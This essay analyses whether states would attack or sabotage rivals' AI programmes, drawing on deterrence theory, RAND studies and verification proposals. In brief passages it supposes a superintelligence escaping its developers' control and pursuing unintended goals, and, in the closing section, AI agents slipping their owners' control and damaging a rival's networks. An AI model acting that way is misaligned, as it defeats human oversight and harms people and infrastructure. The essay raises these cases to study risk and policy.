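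The evidence about China is mixed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from the think tank IAPS, Oscar Delaney expects Beijing to follow American work closely and doubts that American laboratories could keep its spies out. But a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models, the kind of AI behind today's leading systems, will ever scale up to superintelligence. Even if spies reported exactly what an American laboratory was doing, a sceptical leader could still think the work would not lead to superintelligence. Delaney adds that a sudden breakthrough might surprise China, though he thinks this unlikely because progress has been fairly steady.

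Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to transformative AI, in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in such a game know from the start that the technology is transformative, so the game cannot show whether leaders would believe a rival's claim, though it may show how they would act if they did. Root's model has a similar limit if both players know what the prize is worth.

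Katzke and Futerman reason that if China can steal American research, it can keep up and the American lead is worth little, but if it cannot, it may attack. However, a government whose spies have failed has lost its best evidence that an attack is necessary. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poor information can make a state more willing to attack, but only when the expected gain exceeds the losses from a war, which would be enormous against a nuclear power.

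### Why war may be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, do not ask whether AGI is coming. They ask what would happen between states if progress towards it continued. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four variables they use:

1. what kind of power shift leaders expect
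2. how well different preventive strategies would work
3. what those strategies would cost
4. how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, including excessive demands from a stronger rival

These variables fit the threshold test well. The nature of the shift corresponds to d, effectiveness to s and cost to C. The fourth affects L, because a power shift matters more if the rival is likely to exploit it. None corresponds to p, the chance that the capability is real, but Burdette and Demelash discuss leaders' beliefs separately. They think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and give its first owner a lasting lead. A leader who doubts any of these has less reason to attack. For example, if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that has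 fallen behind can expect to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This may seem odd, since the state losing the race has more to fear.

The four variables suggest an explanation. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it can do. It may also have better cyberweapons and defences, which would make an attack more effective and less damaging to itself. A state that is losing the race has to decide while AGI is still a forecast, and it would be attacking a rival at least as strong as itself.

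The nuclear record supports the same conclusion. Israel and the United States carried out the main peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes, and by all accounts both already had nuclear weapons while their targets did not. Egypt, which had none, never carried out its plan to attack Dimona. But the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons in 1949 or China in 1964. The states that had nuclear weapons attacked weak followers but not strong ones. If AGI follows the same pattern, a small country trying to build its own would be in more danger from an American monopoly than China would.

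Sabotage could be likely even if war is unlikely, because covert sabotage need not lead to war. The working paper compares the chances of preventive *wars*. Its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the chances of preventive *attacks* but still describes only war as improbable. Burdette and Demelash could therefore be right about war even if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that states will sabotage each other's projects.

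### Would AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on superintelligence overcoming nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts it could do. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with superintelligence would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 13% (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If the chance for each weapon were 99.9%, the chance of destroying all of them would be 82%, so at least one would still survive nearly one time in five. Fearon's main objection is that nobody could know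 these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys and move its weapons at random. If AI ever made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a state could put its missile submarines in a large lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

A nearly perfect missile defence faces similar difficulties. The attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs by other means. Fearon notes that smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. He also expects cyberattacks on nuclear command systems to do only temporary harm, and states can reduce that danger by disconnecting those systems from outside networks.

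Economic growth would not help much either. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions rather than wrestling matches, because the outcome depends less on strength than on how much risk each side will accept. A country whose survival was at stake would probably accept more risk than a richer one that wanted to dominate it. In the threshold test, d is therefore low when the rival has a secure nuclear force. Fearon concludes that the prospect of AGI does not justify an intense arms race or a military attack.

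Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that Fearon wrongly treats what is hard to conceive as improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly conceive of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They suggest that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to set d at zero, but not a reason to set it at any particular higher number. Fearon had partly anticipated the reply, writing that if one may imagine any power that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere at once. That would be a poor guide for most governments, but a frightened leader might accept it.

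Another objection is that AI might speed up research so much that Fearon's countermeasures come too late. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the world has made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Navies plan submarines decades ahead, so they might not adapt in time. Fearon accepts that time lags could matter in conventional warfare, but he expects new ideas to take time to become weapons, because people still have to build factories and train crews. If both sides had similar AI, it would speed up the countermeasures too. The objection is strongest if one side has a long lead and its rival does not notice.

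Fearon and his critics mostly agree about the danger of crises. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but accepts that in a tense crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike.

### What matters is what leaders believe

Mueller's chapter focuses on what leaders think AGI could do rather than what it could actually do. Even if a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, a leader who expects one may act on that fear. Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state that fears such a strike might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

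The nearest precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Soviet leaders answered with research and countermeasures rather than an attack. But their scientists had assured them that a missile shield was distant and easy to defeat. Chinese leaders would be in a worse position if their advisers told them AGI was a year away and knew no way to counter it. The precedent is therefore reassuring mainly about slow shifts in power.

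Mueller's suggestion that China might prefer to follow American developers is another reason to expect restraint. If China's leaders thought they could put AGI to better use than the Americans, they would have reason not to destroy the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. China's emphasis on spreading AI through its economy fits this strategy, and so do American accusations that Chinese developers are extracting capabilities from American models. But a country that wanted to win the race and was slightly behind might behave in much the same way. Following also makes sense only if China's leaders expect to be able to catch up, so they would have to reconsider if they came to believe that the first owner's lead would last.

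Rendall and colleagues offer a simpler reason to expect restraint. They argue that superintelligence remains theoretical, so leaders without concrete evidence or experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one that handles online shopping.

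Their claim about leaders' disbelief is plausible, but they give no direct evidence of what leaders think. In the 1940s some senior advisers did doubt weapons that nobody had seen before, as Cherwell mistakenly did with the V-2. But unfamiliarity alone does not guarantee disbelief, since Reagan believed in a space shield that no one had built, and Soviet leaders feared it.

Rendall and colleagues are not reassured by the prospect that leaders will disbelieve AGI claims. AI developers might lose control of a superintelligence that pursued unintended goals, which could lead to human extinction. A leader who thinks superintelligence is fiction will not bomb a rival's data centres to prevent it, but will not insist on safety rules at home either. Evidence that belatedly convinced a government that superintelligence was possible might make it both more careful with its own AI and more frightened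 of its rival's.

### Could an attack stop an AI industry?

In March 2026, while the United States and Israel were bombing Iran, Iran struck data centres in Gulf states. The strikes show that a regional power can hit data centres, which are large, fixed buildings that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Iran was retaliating for the bombing, so the strikes are not evidence of a preventive motive. The Gulf states were within easy range and had no nuclear weapons. An attacker striking data centres in the United States or China would have to send missiles or aircraft against a nuclear power's homeland, and the defenders might not know at first whether the missiles were conventional.

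Hitting a few buildings is also much easier than stopping an industry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that MAIM's threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development over dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make such an attack even harder. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to put resilience ahead of either winning the race or slowing it down. But Mueller points out that duplicating facilities and tightening security could slow a country's own progress, and an attacker can always look for the weakest point.

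An attack might not have to destroy everything, though. Suppose a developer's computing power is growing fourfold each year. Destroying half of it would set the developer back about six months, and destroying nine-tenths about 20 months. The American lead over China is perhaps two or three months, so even the smaller loss could change who was ahead. This assumes progress depends entirely on computing power and the developer rebuilds at its old pace.

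The victim could also retaliate against the attacker's data centres. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept such an exchange because it would lose less than the leader. A threat to respond in kind may therefore not deter it, and the leading state would have to threaten something worse.

An AI model is also harder to destroy than a reactor. Israel could set Iraq back by wrecking one building, but bombing the data centre where a company trained its model would not erase copies stored elsewhere. Strikes are therefore more useful before AGI exists, when the attacker has less reason to be sure it is coming.

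#### Sabotage instead of bombs

Covert sabotage is more feasible than bombing. An attacker could corrupt software, bribe or threaten researchers, or damage power supplies. Mueller notes that such attacks are hard to deter because they can be cheap and anonymous. But attacks small enough to hide probably achieve less. After Stuxnet, Iran went on to enrich far more uranium. Sabotage could happen often without slowing a large AI industry much.

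#### Would anyone see the moment coming?

A government planning a preventive attack has to know when to launch it. Israel could aim to strike the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they held fuel, and inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium in kilograms. A RAND researcher sees no obvious equivalent to these markers for AI and doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

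The speed of AI progress also makes an attack hard to time. At the pace METR measured, the length of task AI can complete roughly triples in six months, and six months is a short time for a government to confirm a report, prepare an attack and approve it. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the final leap being sudden, because a gradual one would not be decisive. But the more sudden the leap, the less warning a rival has, and if progress is slow enough for the rival to watch, the rival can also copy it. The window for a well-timed attack may therefore be very narrow, and a government that wanted to be safe would have to strike early, on the basis of a forecast.

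### What would raise the risk

For a nuclear-armed rival, the main risk of an open attack is nuclear war. Suppose its leader thinks that living under the other side's AGI would be as bad as a nuclear war. The attack then makes sense only if p × d × s is larger than the chance that it would start such a war. With p at 0.5 and d and s at 0.2, the product is 2%, so a leader who saw a 5% risk of nuclear war would hold back. If the leader were certain that AGI was coming and would be decisive, as Katzke and Futerman assume, p and d would both be 1, the product would be 20%, and the same leader would attack.

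The numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on belief when the fear of war is held constant. A leader might also think subjugation worse than nuclear war. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept terrible risks in an AI race.

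If nothing else changes, a rival that hears an AGI claim will probably watch, copy, spy and speed up its own work rather than attack. The best evidence is that the superpowers did not attack each other over the Soviet bomb, the missile gap or SDI. The table lists events that could change this prediction.

| Event | What would change | Likely response | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over something else, such as Taiwan | The extra cost of hitting AI targets falls | Strikes on data centres or chip plants | Evidence from wartime raids on nuclear and rocket sites and from the Gulf in 2026 |
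| A large government AGI project on a few sites | The claim looks more real, and the project easier to stop | Sabotage, or plans for a strike | Mixed evidence: Iraq and Syria lost single reactors, but nobody attacked Pakistan's Kahuta plant |
| One state builds AGI and others are close behind | The leader can attack more safely | Pressure or force against weaker followers | Analogy with nuclear monopolies |
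| Proof that AI can track submarines or disable nuclear command systems | AGI looks decisive even against a nuclear power | New weapons and countermeasures, with more danger in a crisis | Analogy with SDI |
| Clear signs that a rival's AI is rapidly improving itself | AGI looks both close and decisive | Greatest risk of open attack between nuclear powers | Argument, with no close precedent |

The prediction about war is the best supported, because a raid cannot start a war that is already under way. Mueller points out that China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan, even if neither had thought much about AGI before. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

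A government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would matter partly because rivals would find it hard to dismiss as advertising. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme for AGI in 2024. Katzke and Futerman observe that gathering the work in one place for secrecy would make it more vulnerable to a single attack. Such a project could therefore raise both p and s, whereas speeches by a dozen companies raise neither very much.

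The last event in the table would be the most dangerous, and it has the weakest support. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he began with a naval blockade rather than an air strike. Signs that an AI was improving itself would probably be harder to interpret. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly with help from AI. This was a weak sign of self-improvement, and no government publicly treated it as a reason to threaten an attack, but a speed-up of that size may be too small to frighten anyone.

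## Should the leading state want its claims believed?

No government threatened an attack over the faster progress at Anthropic, and this calm may both help and hurt the United States. If China's leaders doubt that AGI is near, they have no reason to bomb American data centres, but they also have little reason to accept limits on their own AI in return for limits on America's. Their doubts might also end suddenly. Stalin kept the Soviet bomb project small until Hiroshima, then made it a top priority within two weeks. A leader who changed their mind that quickly about a rival's AGI might have little time left to bargain.

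The threshold test suggests that a rival can be willing to negotiate but not to attack. Suppose that China would lose 100 if the United States had a decisive AGI. An attack has a 20% chance of stopping the Americans but carries an expected loss of 5, mostly because it might start a nuclear war. Agreed limits have only a 10% chance of working, but their expected loss is 0.5. The table shows how high p, the chance that the American claim is true, must be for each option to be worthwhile.

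| Chance that AGI would be decisive (d) | Limits worthwhile if p is | Attack worthwhile if p is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 0.25 | impossible (1.25) |
| 0.5 | above 0.1 | above 0.5 |
| 1 | above 0.05 | above 0.25 |

In an example with invented numbers, a rival that is sure AGI is coming, but sees only a one-in-five chance that it would be decisive, will negotiate and never attack, while a rival that is only 30% sure it is coming, but certain it would be decisive, will attack. In this example, the leading state can let a rival believe that the leading state's AI is very good. It has more to fear from a rival that expects AI to settle the contest between them.

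### Speaking softly about power

In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises a state that leads the race, and whose rival is nervous, to avoid overselling AGI's "game-changing military and coercive potential". Mueller adds that the American government has a small voice on AGI compared with companies and individuals, who have strong reasons to oversell it to attract investment.

OpenAI's paper on international security describes a scenario of faster research in which, by the time the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deploys, science is fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's life. The paper urges American planners to prepare and avoids predicting dates, but a Chinese officer responsible for missile submarines could reasonably read the passage as a warning. Foreign officials may not care that a private company wrote it. *Demonstrating Restraint*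 (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

The American government has also used strong language about AI. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

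Some evidence suggests that people's expectations about AGI's power affect the risks they would take in responding to a rival. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. How seriously they considered responses that might make a crisis more dangerous depended on how large and lasting they thought the first mover's advantage would be. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured acting against China's progress. Chinese leaders may reason differently from these participants.

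Playing down AGI has limits. Mueller warns that foreigners will believe a state's actions over its words when the two differ, and American companies are spending heavily on AI. Playing it down could also weaken the case for safety rules at home. However, the advice doesn't require hiding what AI can do. If Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome a well-hidden nuclear force, American officials could follow the advice by saying so.

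### Shortening the period of doubt

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks doubt is the greater danger. Her chapter in Kreps and colleagues starts from Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones and so assume the worst. AI makes the two harder to tell apart because there are no missiles to count and much of the progress is in private code, data and computing clusters. Companies may also act in ways their governments did not intend.

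Kreps therefore thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when everyone suspects that something is coming but nobody knows how close it is. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as a precedent. If development is fast and visible, the period is shorter and rivals can adjust their expectations as they go. Kreps assumes that visible development lets governments see published test results, the scale of training and some facts about each model, while the designs stay secret. AGI might then help to keep the peace, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

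She concedes in her chapter that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress loses if its rival hides its own. China might judge that secrecy would give it an advantage in a crisis. Governments might also trust an AI's forecasts too much and act on its errors.

The Cold War only partly supports her argument. Satellites ended fears of a missile gap by showing Americans how few missiles the Soviets had, without either side having to build faster. Washington's public correction of the record may even have contributed to the Cuban crisis, if it humiliated Khrushchev.

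The commitment problem raises a more serious objection. In the earlier example, states A and B both knew exactly when the new weapon would arrive and what it would do, and A attacked for that reason. Visible progress can prevent wars that start from a mistake, but it can also confirm a well-founded fear. In Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection prevents war only because the watched state decides not to build, and American companies show no sign of stopping.

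The case for speed also depends on when AGI is expected. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so racing could shorten a long period of doubt. If AGI is only a few years away, racing would shorten that period only a little and leave less time to set up monitoring. Brundage, writing in the same volume, adds that competition is already reducing what outsiders learn. Companies that once held back models for many months now often give external testers a few days or weeks. Kreps's argument for visible progress still holds, but hurrying may make such progress harder to achieve.

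### Promising not to use the advantage

A rival that believes in AGI might still not act preventively if it trusted the leading state not to abuse the technology. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could earn that trust. They define *restraint* as not threatening the survival of other states, even if AI made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling".

They see two main obstacles. The United States would make its promise while still constrained but have to keep it after AGI had removed many of those constraints. Its intentions might also change, because new leaders take office and great power may change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest show that even a convincing promise fails if the rival thinks such a change is too likely. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being trampled, and a war would certainly prevent the trampling. The rival then waits only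 if it thinks the chance of a change in intentions is 10% or less.

The leading state cannot prove its good intentions by spending money. Spending is a credible signal only if a bluffer would not match it, but a state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains the most from avoiding an early war, so it would spend at least as much as an honest state. A useful signal has to make domination itself less attractive. In Patell and Guest's basic model, the penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate must be at least as large as the gain from domination, which could be enormous.

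Their proposals range from steps that Washington could take now to speculative machinery.

| Measure | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Whether officials keep repeating the promise | Voters may not punish a president for breaking it |
| A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | The text of the law | A very short war fought by machines might fall outside it |
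| Rules telling American AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | The published rules, but hardly whether models obey them | Developers can retrain a model cheaply |
| American AI chips kept abroad, for remote use, which the host could seize | How many chips the host holds | A country made rich by AGI might not miss them, or might retake them |
| Weapons that work only in reply to an attack, or not inside a rival's borders | The weapons, after very intrusive inspection | Either side might fool the sensors, or build others without the limits |
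| Automatic shutdown of important American systems after a first strike | The trigger, if the United States opened it to inspection | A false alarm could cripple the country |

Some of these measures could alarm a rival. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might suggest that such weapons were coming. The last three are far outside normal policy, and Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would accept them today. They think several modest measures together might be enough, because a real rival would be unsure about both the danger and the promise.

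Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that it would use that advantage to trample the rival. The combined risk is 12.5%, above the 10% at which war becomes worthwhile. Measures that cut the last probability to 25% lower the risk to about 6%, and the rival waits. If the rival were certain of the first two, restraint would have to push the last probability below 10%. Reassurance is therefore easier while the rival still doubts the claim, which is a reason to start early.

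The promise might not have to last forever. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up or gain some other advantage, so it needs protection only until then. The United States could, for instance, agree to wait a fixed time after its AI reached some milestone before recovering what it had handed over. If its lead were two or three months, that time might be short. But if a small lead in AI grows into a large one, the rival may never catch up, and it would be vulnerable once the promise expired.

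### Relying less on what the rival believes

MAIM's threats of sabotage would keep the peace only if rivals could judge each other's progress accurately. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States.

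A state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a dash to superintelligence and order sabotage. They might also miss a new Chinese model design altogether. More spying would help, but the spies who measure a rival's progress could also steal its methods, so each side has reason to shut them out.

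The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr proposes an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and make their own societies harder to damage. The United States would also keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side could seize control. If a sudden leap came, the pledges would be hardest to keep just when they were needed.

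Frelinger and Mueller put resilience first in their AGI Rideout strategy, which would strengthen the AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They say the strategy should serve the United States whatever course AGI takes. It does not require an agreement with China or depend on what Beijing believes. In the earlier table, if an attack's chance of success is halved to 10%, a rival certain that AGI would be decisive attacks only when p is above 0.5, up from 0.25. At that chance of success, a rival that puts d at 0.5 never attacks.

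Resilience conflicts with some forms of reassurance because, as Mueller notes, a state cannot fully protect itself and also fully reassure a rival by staying vulnerable. A rival that sees its last chance to interfere disappearing, as Israel did while Iran rebuilt its missiles in 2025, might attack before the hardening is finished. Companies may also resist the expense. Still, hardened data centres threaten nobody directly, which makes them a safer investment than most responses to an AI race.

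### Evidence that could cross a border

Believing that AGI matters does not lead to agreement if neither side can check on the other. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that developers' own reports are not a sufficient check. Each of the other ways of checking reveals different information and has different drawbacks for the discloser.

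An outside evaluation shows a rival what the tested models could do on a given date, but only if the rival trusts the evaluator. Publishing the evidence may also help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's best material. An ability to break codes would be easier to prove, but Chinese officials would then replace their codes, and the United States would lose the chance to read their messages.

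Shared tests, which each country runs on its own models, would give both sides comparable scores while keeping the models at home. A country that shared its tests would mainly reveal which dangers it was looking for. Either country could cheat by testing a weaker model than its best, so a low score would prove little. A more basic problem, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI but none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. Arrangements between the two countries will take at least one to two years to emerge, according to the same paper. At the pace METR reports, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

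#### Inspecting computing sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting secret training or data centres into three groups: those that need little or no access, those that need the suspected country's permission, and those that rely on rules for advanced chips. Verification usually aims to check how much computation a developer uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses computation as a stand-in for danger, because AI safety is too poorly understood to write a rule about danger itself.

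An inspector would learn that a large training run was under way, and roughly how large, but not what the model could do, because better algorithms could produce a stronger model from the same computation. The inspection might harm the host much more than it helped the inspector. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, warn that inspections could expose algorithms, training data and the ways a country uses its AI, including military weaknesses. A list of sites would also help anyone planning to bomb them. Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They also stress how hard it is to prove a negative, since a country can open every declared site and still be unable to show that it has no others.

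An essay in War on the Rocks considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Such a deal suits both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A side that does expect this gains more by hiding a run than by exchanging warnings. The belief that AGI would be decisive therefore makes an attack more tempting and also makes it harder to trust a treaty.

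Newer methods might reduce what inspections give away. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes checks based on oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. The researchers caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

#### The incident channel

The two governments have already agreed on a channel for reporting AI accidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in September and kept chip controls out of it. Leaving out chip controls made the system easier to accept, since neither side had to give up anything it was competing for.

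Suppose an American company lost control of a group of AI agents and they began to damage Chinese networks. Chinese officials might take this for an attack. The American government could quickly tell them that it was an accident and how to block the agents. They would learn that American AI was capable of the damage and that its owners had lost control of it. This admission would be more believable than a boast because no government would enjoy making it, though a government that had planned the attack could send the same message. Technical details that Chinese experts could test for themselves would make the message more convincing, but Chinese officials would still learn little from it about how close the Americans were to AGI.
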